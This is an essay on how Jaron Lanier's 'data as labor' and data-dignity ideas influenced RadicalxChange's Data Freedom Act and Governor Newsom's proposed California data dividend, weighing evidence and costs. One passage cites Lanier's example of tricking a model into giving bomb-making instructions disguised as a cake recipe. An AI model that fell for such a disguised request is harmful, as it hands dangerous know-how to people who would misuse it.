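# Jaron Lanier's influence on the data dividend proposals of Gavin Newsom and Andrew Yang

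## Lanier's idea of paying people for the data they supply

A data dividend pays people, directly or through the state, a share of the money companies make from data. Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed one in 2019. Andrew Yang, who had just run for the Democratic presidential nomination, launched a Data Dividend Project in 2020. RadicalxChange, a community that designs new rules for markets and democracy, drafted a law that would let people bargain over their data in groups. By then, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had been arguing for years that technology companies should pay people for their data. How much he influenced the three schemes depends first on what he proposed, and his proposal changed a good deal between 2013 and 2026.

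Lanier is one of the founders of virtual reality. He started a company in the field in 1984 and now works at Microsoft, where his title is "prime unifying scientist". In Pangambam S's transcript of *StarTalk* (2026), he describes an agreement that lets him criticize Microsoft in public if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. He objects to how companies profit from the data people supply when they tag photographs, write reviews and translate sentences. Companies use this data to target advertisements and build AI systems, but don't pay the people who supplied it. Those people get free services in return, which Lanier considers a bad trade.

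### From a book to a bargaining body

Lanier argued at length for paying people for their data in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). In an interview about the book, which A World That Just Might Work republished as *Tech visionary JARON LANIER(2013)* (2026), he presented such payment as a way to restore the American middle class. In *In the Clutches of Big Data*, an essay for the German cultural institute ifa, he credits the idea to the computing pioneer Ted Nelson, who in the 1960s suggested a universal system of tiny payments for whatever people contribute to a digital network. In the same essay, he explains "siren servers", his name for the operations at the center of such networks. Once a service has overtaken its rivals, people more or less have to use it, and whoever runs it can set the terms.

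The economic argument came five years later in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018), which Lanier wrote with Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, and three others. The paper contrasts two attitudes to data. Under "data as capital", data are a kind of exhaust that people give off while they consume things, and the company that collects them owns them. Under "data as labor", supplying data is work, and payment for it is earned income.

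The two attitudes lead to different incentives. Modern AI systems learn from examples of people doing things. An expert who could supply excellent examples has little reason to do so for free, so companies settle for what they can get from ordinary users. Lanier and his coauthors cite reCAPTCHA, the test that has web users label images to prove that they are human. They suspect that this arrangement produces worse data, which limits how much AI can add to productivity.

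"Should We Treat Data as Labor?", which Lanier co-wrote, attributes the lack of a market in data partly to habit, because users got used to free services before anyone knew what the data were worth. It attributes the rest to monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. A monopsonist keeps the price down by buying less. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when pay rises by one percent. In the textbook model, the wage is the worker's value to the firm multiplied by *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the elasticity. Workers therefore get half of their value to the firm at an elasticity of one, and a third at an elasticity of one half.

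Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cited work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that put the elasticity well below one. Their own unfinished study of a Microsoft program that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points found an even lower figure. They read this as a sign of strong buyer power, and they may be right. But it also weakens their argument that payment gives people an incentive to supply data. If people search about as much whether or not they are paid, payment will move money to users without bringing in much more data. The incentive argument seems much stronger for work such as translation than for everyday searches such as looking up the weather.

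The authors thought rival companies, governments, and a "data labor union" that could call a strike might push back against the siren servers. They also noted that Microsoft might benefit if people saw themselves as producers online, since Facebook and Google relied more on free data. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, so they had a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. *Should we treat data as labor? Let's open up the discussion*, their short companion piece for the Brookings Institution, also raised the idea of a "minimum data wage".

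Later in 2018 Lanier and Weyl published *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* in Harvard Business Review. They now called the bargaining body a "mediator of individual data", or MID.

### Labor, property and basic income

Lanier now uses the term "data dignity" for the principle that people should get credit and payment for the data they supply, and have a say in how others use it. In a podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), he said that the research field was first called "data as labor", and that the newer name came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

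Data as labor is different from data as a property right, the view that data about a person belong to that person, who may withhold or sell them. RadicalxChange's *data coalitions and escrow agents* argues that private property in data sets off a race to the bottom, because data about one person often reveal a lot about others. If your neighbor is going to sell data that give away most of what a buyer wants to know about you, you might as well sell first, and for less. Unlike separate owners, a union that bargains for everyone at once can hold the price up.

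Lanier's own work blurs the line between treating data as labor and treating it as property. In the 2018 paper he and his co-authors call data "user possessions", list their ownership as "individual", and welcome European privacy law for shifting ownership towards users. *Paying for Data* (2019), on the economics blog Digitopoly, interpreted the whole plan as a way to give consumers property rights and a cheaper means of defending them. That is a fair reading of the plan's legal side, since people need some right to withhold data before they can strike. The labor view still differs in its reason for payment, which is that somebody did something useful, and in its insistence on bargaining together.

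A universal basic income differs more sharply from paying people for data, since it goes to everyone whether or not they contributed anything. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues list it under data as capital, as a consolation for workers displaced by machines. Lanier objects to it partly because of dignity. He told Eagleman that he did not want a future in which everybody lives on a basic income and has to "be the same and feel useless". According to the notes to a May 2026 Foresight Institute podcast, *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he also considers basic income unstable and thinks a "creativity economy" would spread the gains from AI better.

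### How a MID would work

A MID would be larger than a person and smaller than a nation, something like a union. *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* (2019), by the consultancy Xische, describes how a MID works, drawing on a series that Lanier made for the New York Times. A company that wants members' data has to ask the MID, which can agree terms or refuse. The MID collects the money and passes it on to members, either as the company uses the data or in a lump sum at the end of the year. Members can choose a free service instead of payment.

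The union's bargaining power comes from its ability to withhold data. One person who withholds photographs from a social network does it no harm, but the union in the 2018 paper would control the platform's access to all its members' data and could cut off that access in a strike. On a social network, friends would press each other not to break the strike. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also wanted the union to certify the quality of data and help members learn to earn more.

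Lanier's favorite example is the translator. Automatic translation services have to scan new work by human translators every day because language keeps changing with the news, even though the machine seems to do the job by itself. Lanier told the website Edge that this arrangement is like a religion in which people work for a god and the priests keep the proceeds.

Suppose a translator in Lisbon puts a news story about a new tax into Portuguese. Today a translation service copies both versions, its model learns the new term, and the service supplies it to the next customer who needs it. The translator gets nothing and may lose that customer. Now suppose she and 4,999 colleagues belong to a mediator of individual data (MID), which negotiates a license fee of $1 million a year for the service to use their sentences (all figures are invented). The MID keeps a tenth for its costs and has $900,000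 to distribute to its members.

If the group splits the money equally, each member gets $180. If it pays by usefulness, and the Lisbon translator's sentences account for a thousandth of the total, she gets $900, while a colleague who mostly translates stock phrases gets almost nothing. Unlike an equal split, paying by usefulness requires tracing each member's contribution, but it also gives the Lisbon translator a reason to translate the next difficult story well.

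Lanier and Weyl left open where MIDs would come from. Digitopoly described it as unclear whether they would form on their own, in which case they might just be more technology companies, or grow out of regulation, as banks do.

Pelican Crossing (2019), a technology blog, reports an estimate by Lanier that a household of four could gain $20,000 a year, and Digitopoly attributes the same figure to Lanier and Weyl together. The 2018 paper contains no household estimate. Paying $5,000 to each of the roughly 327 million Americans of 2018 would have taken about $1.6 trillion, which was 8% of the country's output and more than eight times the worldwide revenue of Google's parent company and Facebook combined.

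So the figure only works as a forecast of an economy in which AI does much of the work and the people who supply the data collect much of the returns. It cannot describe a share of the advertising money that existed at the time. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cited projections that AI might automate up to half of all jobs within decades, and thought that data labor could then make up a significant fraction of national income. Digitopoly's author, who had taken part in disputes over music royalties, thought Lanier and Weyl were being unrealistic. Other critics say that payments would be tiny, or that privacy should not be for sale.

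### The turn to AI

Lanier applied the same principle to chatbots and image generators when they arrived. According to the trade publication NAB Amplify, he argued in his New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I." (April 2023) that a large model is best understood as a form of social collaboration that combines many people's work, and that the way to make the model less opaque is to reveal who those people are. In a talk at Berkeley that autumn, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (UCTV, 2023), he proposed explaining each output by calculating which inputs had influenced it most.

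Lanier described to Eagleman how this might work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a Christmas card would get the card and a list of its twelve most important sources, and could ask to replace one source with another. He also sees a safety benefit. If someone tricks a model into giving bomb-making instructions by disguising the request as a cake recipe, the list would still include a document about bombs. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he compared the idea to citation in science, saying, "We don't erase each other," according to the university's report, *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026).

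In a column that July about his *StarTalk* interview, *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (2026), Marie Boran wrote that Lanier's argument had more or less come full circle to the book. He had returned to its principle, but his view of who should get the money had changed a great deal. In 2018 he regarded nearly everyone who went online as a data worker. In the 2023 essay, according to NAB Amplify, the money would go first to the most unusual and influential contributors. The system would not necessarily count the billions of people whose contributions were "ambient", though unions and guilds might bring more of them in over time. Any scheme that sends every resident the same check is therefore further from his later position than from his earlier one.

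### Tracing one person's part

Lanier's idea assumes that someone can work out whose data mattered. Eagleman asked him why the credit should stop with John Smith if a model writes a poem and lists Smith as the main influence, since Smith's own poems came out of everything he had read and heard.

Lanier replies that tracing work back to its sources has to stop somewhere. He thinks people should treat authors as sources "on faith", even though every author also mixes other people's work, because technology makes no sense unless it serves somebody. Where one person has plainly copied another, copyright law can apply. The result would be "rough justice". This is a decent answer to the philosophical worry, and courts and publishers already use something similar, but it doesn't produce the number a MID would need to pay the Lisbon translator.

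For that, the 2018 authors looked to a statistical tool called the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had adapted to machine learning the year before. It estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Write *L* for the model's error and ∇*L* for the direction in which an example pulls the model's internal settings. The influence of a training example *z* on an output *y* is then

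−∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H* records how sharply the error curves as the settings change. Roughly, if *z* and *y* pull the same way, *z* helped to produce *y*. The catch is that *H* has a row and a column for every setting in the model, and large models have billions of settings. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues said that they were pursuing the approach at Microsoft and admitted that many conceptual and computational problems remained.

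Some of the computational obstacles to tracing a model's output back to its training data have since been overcome. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate form of influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training text for passages that match its output word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the output.

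The conceptual problem is harder, and faster computers won't solve it. If ten thousand translators have all supplied the same rendering of "good morning", removing any one of them changes nothing, so each scores about zero, even though removing all of them would leave the model unable to translate the phrase. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging a person's contribution over every possible group of contributors, which gives the ten thousand equal shares. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added person, so nobody can compute the value exactly for a large model.

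Lanier knows about the problem. He told Eagleman that a system would need "a fungibility measure, not just an influence measure", which would show that a million people could have filled the first slot on the list. If you ask for a cat playing a banjo, for example, it could have been any cat. This makes payment workable for rare contributions by giving up on paying for most of the common ones.

Nearly all of Lanier's examples are things that people make on purpose, and his idea barely addresses the large class of data that they don't. Pelican Crossing objects that much of the trade is in data that people give off without noticing, such as browsing trails and mouse movements. It also cites the critic Will Rinehart on the inferences that companies draw for themselves. These inferences have no author in the way that a translated sentence does.

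Even perfect tracing would determine only how to divide the money, not how much there should be. Digitopoly compares this with music, where economists still argue over the right price every few years even though the rights are clear, collecting agencies exist, and a regulator oversees the system.

### Five questions and three grades of evidence

Schemes that pay people for data differ, even though the word "dividend" is used for all of them. Five questions can be used to distinguish them, and Lanier's answers to these questions changed.

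| Question | Lanier in 2018 | Lanier from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Platforms that use the data | Companies that run AI models |
| Who gets the money? | Anyone who joins a MID | The most influential contributors first |
| For what? | Everyday activity online as well as deliberate work | Data that are unusually useful to a model |
| Through which body? | A MID | Left open at first; later unions and guilds |
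| Who sets the amount? | The MID and the company, by bargaining | Influence scores for each share; the total is left open |

A scheme can resemble Lanier's without owing anything to him, so influence needs separate evidence. If records show that Lanier or a close collaborator such as Weyl met, advised or wrote to the people behind a scheme before they announced it, then they had the chance to learn from him, though they may have ignored what they heard. If those people named Lanier or his work as a source, that is better evidence that he influenced the content, though politicians like to cite respectable names after the fact.

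Shared vocabulary alone is the weakest evidence of influence. Nelson had the idea of paying contributors half a century before Lanier's book, and RadicalxChange notes that other scholars were writing about it around the same time as Lanier and Weyl. The terms "data dignity" and "mediator of individual data" suggest a link to Lanier's circle, but "dividend" hardly does. When Eagleman said that Lanier campaigned for "digital dividends", Lanier answered with his own names for the idea, and Eagleman later wondered whether he had made up the phrase himself.

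## RadicalxChange and collective bargaining over data

Of the three schemes, RadicalxChange's is the easiest to connect with Lanier, because Glen Weyl, who proposed MIDs with Lanier in 2018, founded RadicalxChange and helped write its draft law, the Data Freedom Act. Weyl started the nonprofit foundation after he and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets* (2018), which has a chapter on data. Weyl's Microsoft Research staff profile, *E. Glen Weyl*, lists Lanier among his close collaborators.

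There is no record that Lanier ever held a position at RadicalxChange. RadicalxChange (2019) reported that Weyl had named Jennifer Morone and Matt Prewitt as co-directors. When RadicalxChange (2025) announced a new executive director, it thanked its board and several prominent supporters by name, but not Lanier. He may have spoken at the 2019 conference, though that would not amount to holding a position. Arnold, a forum user, announced the talk in *Tristan Harris, Jaron Lanier speaking Mar 23 at RadicalxChange conference Detroit*, but someone replied that the website didn't list him.

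RadicalxChange credits Lanier's book *Who Owns the Future?* as a starting point. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, begin their history of the data dignity movement with the book and say that it sparked the 2018 calls to treat data as labor. It is also on the reading list of the organization's *Data Dignity* page. Together with the help that a close collaborator of Lanier's gave in drafting the act, this is good evidence of influence, although outsiders cannot tell which parts of the joint work with Weyl were Lanier's.

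### The Data Freedom Act

*Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), credits Prewitt, Weyl and others with the first draft. RadicalxChange has dated the act to both 2019 and 2020. The foundation most likely sketched the idea in 2019, as Erichsen and Prewitt recall in *Solving the Social Dilemma* (2020), and released the paper the following year.

The Data Freedom Act would create data coalitions, which would bargain with technology companies over the terms, conditions and price of using their members' data. RadicalxChange's short summary, *The Data Freedom Act*, treats everyone who generates data online as a potential member. Henderson and Prewitt add that the act would set up ways to settle conflicts between coalitions, audit them, and share profits among them.

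The fullest account of daily life under such a law is Prewitt's essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, which looks back from an imagined 2022 in which legislatures have passed one. The essay doesn't set out the law's clauses. In it, a data coalition is an independent body with a legal duty to serve its members, rather like a credit union. Members vote on its decisions directly or through delegates, and they can leave for another coalition if they dislike the result. Henderson and Prewitt would also let people divide their data among several coalitions with different policies.

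Large companies have to negotiate with a coalition before they can use data about any of its members. If talks with the messaging service Slack break down, for example, the members can't use Slack. Prewitt compares this to a strike, and thinks the threat of one would push companies towards better terms and give smaller competitors an opening.

The duty to negotiate covers even trivial data. Prewitt imagines a sensor at a CVS pharmacy recording that an unidentified person walked past on a Saturday afternoon, and says that the person's coalition, "alongside others", would negotiate what CVS could do with this fact. But if CVS doesn't know who walked past, it doesn't know whose coalition to deal with, and finding out would mean collecting more data. The rule could work only if the coalitions made a joint deal for all passers-by.

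Prewitt argues that coalitions would never get this far without legislation, because companies would bypass them and buy data from whoever sold it most cheaply. Somebody has to keep the coalitions independent of the companies and settle disputes when two coalitions represent overlapping data. People must also be able to transfer their rights under existing privacy laws, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), to a coalition. Prewitt compares a ban on such transfers to the "right to work" laws that weaken American labor unions.

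| Question | MID (2018) | Data coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Platforms that use the data | Large companies that use data about members |
| Who gets the money? | Anyone who joins | Members, if their coalition seeks payment; coalitions also share profits |
| For what? | Everyday activity online as well as deliberate work | Any data about a member, including traces left without noticing |
| Through which body? | A MID, whose origin is left open | A coalition set up under a special law |
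| Who sets the amount? | The MID and the company, by bargaining | The coalition and the company, by bargaining |

The act therefore gives the bargaining body a legal origin and covers data that people give off without meaning to, both of which Lanier's plan lacked. But covering those data weakens Lanier's original reason for payment. RadicalxChange's summary calls data "a form of digital labor", but people who walk past a pharmacy produce data without working. Prewitt argues instead that people should have a say because companies use such data to predict and influence them. Payment becomes one aim among several, and some coalitions in Prewitt's essay exist to protect privacy or support research instead.

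### The argument that data are shared

Prewitt argues that people should decide together about their data because one person's data reveal a lot about others, which is also why RadicalxChange objects to private property in data. Erichsen and Prewitt point out that the messages in your mailbox are also in other people's mailboxes, and that your genome reveals much about your parents and cousins. Your tastes resemble your friends' because you have influenced each other.

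Emails and genomes are convincing examples of shared data. A man who sends a saliva sample to a testing company reveals a lot about a sister who didn't. The temperature of your bedroom last night is less obviously shared, though it might help a company predict how similar people heat their homes. Freedman (2023), in the law review article *Data Unions*, would count this too, since companies make their money from what data reveal about groups, such as people of the same age.

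Still, exposing your sister's risk of a disease is very different from slightly improving a forecast about strangers. Your sister has a strong claim to help decide what happens to the sample, but it's much less clear that the strangers do. Prewitt doesn't distinguish between the two cases in his argument.

Erichsen and Prewitt infer that no individual can have total control over "their" data. If you can forward any email you receive, the person who wrote it lacks total control over it. The inference is valid, but it proves less than it seems to, because the law rarely gives anyone total control over anything. A rule that both correspondents must agree before either can sell an email would be consistent. But it would be unworkable for a thread with forty people, since any one of them could block the sale.

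The practical problems with individual control matter more than the logical one. Prewitt uses Gmail as an example of the race to the bottom. If 90% of your emails are to or from Gmail users (an invented figure), Google holds that 90% even if you never open an account, and staying away protects only the other 10%. Most people will give up and join, which exposes a little more of everyone else's mail.

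Henderson and Prewitt give another example, in which someone buys a DNA test from 23andMe. The sale benefits the customer, who learns about their ancestry, but harms relatives who wanted to keep theirs private. The data could also help researchers diagnose genetic diseases, or help insurers discriminate against people with similar genes. The price of the test doesn't reflect any of these wider effects.

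Prewitt concludes from this that groups should vote on decisions about data. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a legislature could decide instead. Erichsen and Prewitt reply that regulators would need "superhuman knowledge" to manage everyone's data, since some people want to share widely and others hardly at all. That is a good reason not to have officials approve each use, but a legislature can forbid a particular harm without knowing everyone's preferences. A 2008 federal law bars American health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, and it protects people who don't belong to a data coalition.

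A data coalition can expose people who never joined it, even though coalitions were supposed to solve the problem of one person's sale exposing others. Suppose three of four siblings belong to a coalition that votes to license its members' genomes to a drug company. The company can now infer a good deal about the fourth sibling's DNA, though she had no vote and gets none of the money. She is no better off than if her siblings had each sold their data separately.

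Henderson and Prewitt accept that coalitions would affect each other as individuals do, and say a regulator must therefore oversee them all. Their reply helps people in rival coalitions, who at least have somebody to complain on their behalf, but it does less for the fourth sibling. It also gives the regulator some of the difficult judgments that Erichsen and Prewitt had said regulators couldn't make.

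One of Henderson and Prewitt's proposals is to share the regulator's job with "escrow agents", neutral bodies that would see both a coalition's data and a buyer's question before deciding whether to release the answer. In their example, Charlie asks where to go on a Saturday night in Chicago. The data point to a place called Sweet Tooth, but the coalition that owns the data only supports healthy eating, and Charlie doesn't want anyone to know how much he likes sugar. Neither side can judge the exchange without seeing what the other wants to hide, so the agent decides for them. But the agents would need common rules, or powerful buyers would look for the most lenient agent.

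A simpler defense is that a coalition of ten million people considers far more of the people affected than any one seller would. This seems right, and it makes large coalitions an improvement on individual sales. But this defense favors a few very large coalitions, while Prewitt wants many that cater to different values.

Payment could make the exposure worse. Freedman supports data unions but doesn't want them to pay a wage for data, because people might then hand over even more. A coalition that exists to earn revenue also has an incentive to share more data, and some of the people this exposes will not be members.

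### What came of the act

No legislature passed the law that Prewitt imagined for 2021. By 2023, Henderson and Prewitt were reporting that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without government support, and that any change strong enough to help would run into entrenched interests. They suggested building coalitions out of existing organizations, such as data cooperatives and universities, until the coalitions were big enough for governments to notice.

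RadicalxChange has also been generous towards schemes that differ from its own. It hosts a paper by the California Data Dividends Working Group, and Erichsen and Prewitt praised Yang's Data Dividend Project even though it aimed to enforce the individual property rights they reject.

More recently, Prewitt has applied the argument to AI. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright and the difficulty of extracting insights from information used to keep the price up. AI makes extraction easy, so most of the value goes to whoever has the money and scale to exploit the information, and everyone else has less reason to produce anything new.

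Vincent and colleagues therefore want journalists, researchers and creative professionals to bargain with AI companies in groups. This focus on people who produce valuable information is closer to Lanier's views since 2023 than the original act was. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to confirm that such groups wouldn't break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from fixing prices. They doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because of AI companies' political power. But the companies could also use that power to oppose the antitrust exemptions.

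RadicalxChange claims that its ideas have had more success than the act itself. Its summary says that the act's principles "greatly influenced" the European Union's Data Union Strategy and a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Further down, it makes the much weaker claim that these are "related developments" that reflect a growing consensus. It doesn't name any official or senator's aide who used the act.

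European officials had the chance to learn from it. Stanford HAI reported in 2021 that RadicalxChange researcher Divya Siddarth and her colleagues had circulated their work among policymakers in Europe and the United States. In *A Comment on the Data Act, Europe's Bold Proposal for IoT Regulation*, Hill, Prewitt and Siddarth (2022) saw many of the act's principles in recent policy. But Henderson and Prewitt later complained that another European law, the Data Governance Act, treated data intermediaries as marketplaces and kept the old focus on individual control.

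The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025), subtitled "Unlocking data for AI", came out in November 2025. "Union" here appears to mean a common European approach to data, not a union of people who supply data. RadicalxChange's contribution to the consultation, *EU Data Union Strategy*, warned that AI was undermining the market for information. But any citizen or business could contribute, and data.europa.eu's *Public consultation on the use of data* (2025) gave the aim as making more data available for AI, whereas a data coalition gets its power from being able to refuse access to data.

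The strategy is a policy statement, not a law. The Commission was still working on related policy in 2026. *EU Commission Launches Targeted Consultation on Safeguarding EU's Data Sovereignty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson, describes a consultation, open until September 8, on Europe's dependence on other countries for data.

The link to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks weaker still. The senators introduced it in July 2025 to let people sue AI companies that use their creative work without consent. Both the bill and the act rest on the view that people should have a say in how companies use what they make. But the act relies on bargaining by groups, while a writer could sue under the bill without joining one.

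The act's clearest successor is *Toward Associational Data Rights*, a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. In it, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) ask Congress and the states to create "Data Rights Associations", which individuals, households, civic institutions and small businesses could join. A regulator would certify the associations, and companies would have to bargain with them in good faith. If they couldn't agree, the dispute would go to a neutral arbitrator, so members wouldn't have to rely on a strike alone to get a deal.

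## Newsom's data dividend and the state's claim on data wealth

Gavin Newsom proposed a data dividend in his State of the State speech on February 12, 2019, five weeks after he became governor of California. He said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data", and that he had asked his team to develop a dividend because data "has value and it belongs to you". Mehrotra (2019), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits*, reported that Newsom didn't describe what form it might take. He also didn't say who would pay, how much, or whether the money would go to individuals. In StateScoop's *On 'data dividend' concept, California's Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy*, a spokesman said that the governor's office was still "sourcing various proposals and ideas".

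Taken literally, Newsom's phrase "it belongs to you" treats data as property, whereas Lanier wants companies to pay people because they did something useful. But one phrase in a speech isn't enough to show that Newsom had a theory of data ownership. By May, his team was considering payments to the state as well as to consumers, and it's hard to see why the state should collect if each person owns their own data.

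### The privacy law he built on

Newsom praised the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the legislature had passed in 2018 and which took effect in January 2020. The act lets Californians find out what data a company has collected about them, ask the company to delete it, and tell the company not to sell it. It originally covered any business that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, held data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or earned at least half its revenue from selling personal data.

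The CCPA allows but doesn't require companies to pay people for permission to collect or sell their data. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (May 2019) that no state or federal law gave people a right to know what their data were worth. Californians could refuse a sale without knowing what their refusal cost the company. The act therefore gave them something to bargain with but didn't help them set a price.

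### Three ways to pay

The Los Angeles Times described three main designs. Technology companies could pay into a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund, where the state saves part of the revenue it collects from oil companies and shares some of the profit among residents. The state could also tax technology companies and redistribute the revenue immediately, or the companies could pay people directly for the right to sell their information.

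| Question | Fund like Alaska's | Tax with redistribution | Payment for permission to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Companies that profit from Californians' data | Companies that profit from Californians' data | The company that wants to sell the data |
| Who gets the money? | Every resident | Consumers | People who agree to the sale |
| For what? | Living in the state | Being someone whose data companies use | Permission |
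| Through which body? | A state fund | The state's tax authority | None |
| Who sets the amount? | The legislature and the fund's returns | The legislature | The company, unless the person can hold out for more |

Alaska can charge for its oil because the state owns most of the land the oil comes from, but Newsom had just told Californians that their data belonged to them, which weakens the comparison. A fund would need another justification, such as that data are a common resource. A tax is easier to defend, since states tax many things they don't own.

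Direct payment fits Newsom's words best but matches Lanier's plan poorly, because each person would deal with the company alone, without a MID to bargain for them. The Los Angeles Times also mentioned a fourth possibility, making businesses pay people for the content they upload. This is much closer to Lanier's plan, since it pays people for things they made.

### Where Newsom got the idea

In May 2019, the Los Angeles Times reported that Lanier had been meeting state lawmakers to discuss potential models for a dividend. The article doesn't say that he met Newsom or the governor's staff. It says that Newsom's team was to work with "national data scientists", who may have included Lanier, but it doesn't name any. No known account describes contact between Lanier and Newsom's office before the speech, and Newsom didn't name him in the passage that proposed the dividend.

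The article shows Lanier's influence on how people talked about the idea. To explain why users might deserve payment, the reporter notes that Instagram became a billion-dollar company with 13 employees, helped by the people who gave it their photographs. Lanier had used the same example in his 2013 book, where he contrasted Instagram with Kodak and its 140,000 workers. The reporter probably got the example from him, directly or indirectly, but that is not evidence of where Newsom got the idea three months earlier.

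Other people have a better claim to have inspired the speech. Jim Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, took credit for suggesting the idea, according to StateScoop. His group had connections in Sacramento from its central role in drafting the CCPA, though an advocate also has good reasons to claim credit for a governor's speech. Three months before the speech, US senator Mark Warner had suggested that California might lead in making companies pay for data, and that consumers could get up to 25% of the value their data create.

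Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, also wrote a 2018 Guardian article headlined "The wealth of our collective data should belong to all of us". Newsom's talk of sharing in the wealth sounds more like Hughes than Lanier, although similar wording is weak evidence that either man influenced him. In Marketplace's *California's governor wants to pay residents data dividend* (2019), the business editor Owen Thomas traced the idea back further, to companies in the first dot-com boom that tried to let consumers sell their attention.

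Steyer therefore has the best-documented claim to have influenced the speech. Lanier's documented contact was with the legislators who took up the idea, and it may have come only after the speech.

### A tax on data dependence

The California Data Dividends Working Group, an informal team of scholars and practitioners, tried to supply the details that Newsom had left out. It released its plan in August 2020, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, later published a version as *A Data Dividend that Works*. The group wanted to tax companies on their "data dependence", meaning how much they rely on collecting and storing people's data.

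Nobody can measure data dependence directly, so the group used the number of users as a stand-in. A company would count the Californians whose data it holds, including unregistered people it can recognize by a cookie or device. This count would determine the company's tax bracket, and the tax would apply to its revenue from California. The group chose revenue over profit because many data companies make little profit while they expand. A second, flat-rate tax would apply to sales of personal data to third parties, so that companies couldn't avoid the first tax by selling data to shrink their user counts.

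The group set no rates, and it was inconsistent about the brackets. In the main text, companies with more users pay a higher rate. In an appendix, the rate falls with each new bracket to keep growth attractive, yet the group still expects larger firms to pay a higher rate than smaller ones. With falling rates, that holds only up to a certain size. Suppose the first million users are free, the next nine million cost $2 each, and all the others cost $1 (invented figures). A company with 10 million users would pay an average of $1.80 per user, while one with 40 million, roughly the state's whole population, would pay $1.20. The largest companies, which the group most wanted to tax, would therefore pay a lower average rate than some smaller ones.

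A new Data Relations Board would decide which companies count as data-dependent and would fund research on better ways to value data. It would also run "public data trusts", which are pools of data that startups could use. Companies that contributed data would get a tax break.

Users who deal with a platform through a data cooperative would count less towards the tax, or not at all, so a company could choose between paying the state and bargaining with its users. An appendix argues for such cooperatives by summarizing a related proposal, with a link to RadicalxChange's Data Freedom Act. The group also describes data as "collective labor" and the tax as a way to recover "unpaid wages", and cites the 2018 paper that Lanier co-wrote. This is good evidence that Lanier's circle influenced the plan, but the group had no official role, and there is no sign that Newsom adopted its work.

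### Why the group didn't want to send checks

The California Data Dividends Working Group wanted to spend the money on public goods such as debt-free college, public wifi, and "baby bonds" (savings accounts the state opens for children at birth). Its main argument was that data become valuable only in bulk. A worker who sews one seam on each shirt can't sell the seams, because people buy only whole shirts. This is a good argument against pricing each person's data separately, but it doesn't rule out equal checks, which don't require individual prices.

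The group objected that equal checks would be tiny. It assumed that a modest data tax might raise $1.31 billion, a tenth of what California expected from its corporate tax in 2019. Split among some 40 million residents, that is about $33 each a year. The group also worried that revenue would fall in recessions and that legislators would then cut school funding to protect a popular payment, as it said might happen in Alaska. That worry is reasonable, but schools would also suffer in a recession if the tax funded them instead of the checks.

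Hill (2019) had already made the same objection in *Gov. Newsom's California data dividend idea is a dead end*, using figures for individual companies. He calculated that if the companies shared out their revenue, each Facebook user would get about $7.35, each Twitter user $2.83 and each Reddit user 30 cents. The actual payments would have to be smaller, since these would leave the companies with nothing, and he thought McDonald's coupons would be worth more.

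Hill doesn't say what period his figures cover, but they seem to cover a single quarter. Paying $2.83 to each of Twitter's 321 million users would cost $908 million, almost exactly Twitter's revenue for the last three months of 2018. Paying $7.35 to two billion Facebook users would cost $14.7 billion, which is less than Facebook's profit alone for that year. Hill also used worldwide averages, and American users bring in much more. StateScoop put Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada at nearly $35 for that quarter.

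The sums have grown since then. Meta (2026), formerly Facebook, reported revenue of $60.8 billion and a profit of $15.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, with 3.6 billion people using its apps each day. That is about $17 of revenue and $4.40 of profit per person, or $68 and $18 a year at the same rate. If North Americans still bring in nearly five times the average, as they did in 2018, Meta makes around $84 a year in profit on each of them, and a dividend of a tenth of that would be about $8.

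So Hill understated the amounts but was right that no single company would send anyone a check worth having. People could also receive payments from banks, insurers and retailers, which hold valuable data too, and twenty payments of $8 would come to $160 a year. But few companies earn nearly as much from each user as Meta does.

The Working Group responded by proposing to pool the $1.31 billion, since $33 does little for one person. The pooled money still wouldn't pay for everything on the group's list. The baby bond scheme the group cites would give $50,000 to $60,000 to each child in the poorest quarter of families. About 450,000 children were born in California in 2019, so these bonds would cost at least $5.6 billion a year, more than four times what the tax was supposed to raise.

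### What happens if the payments depend on usefulness

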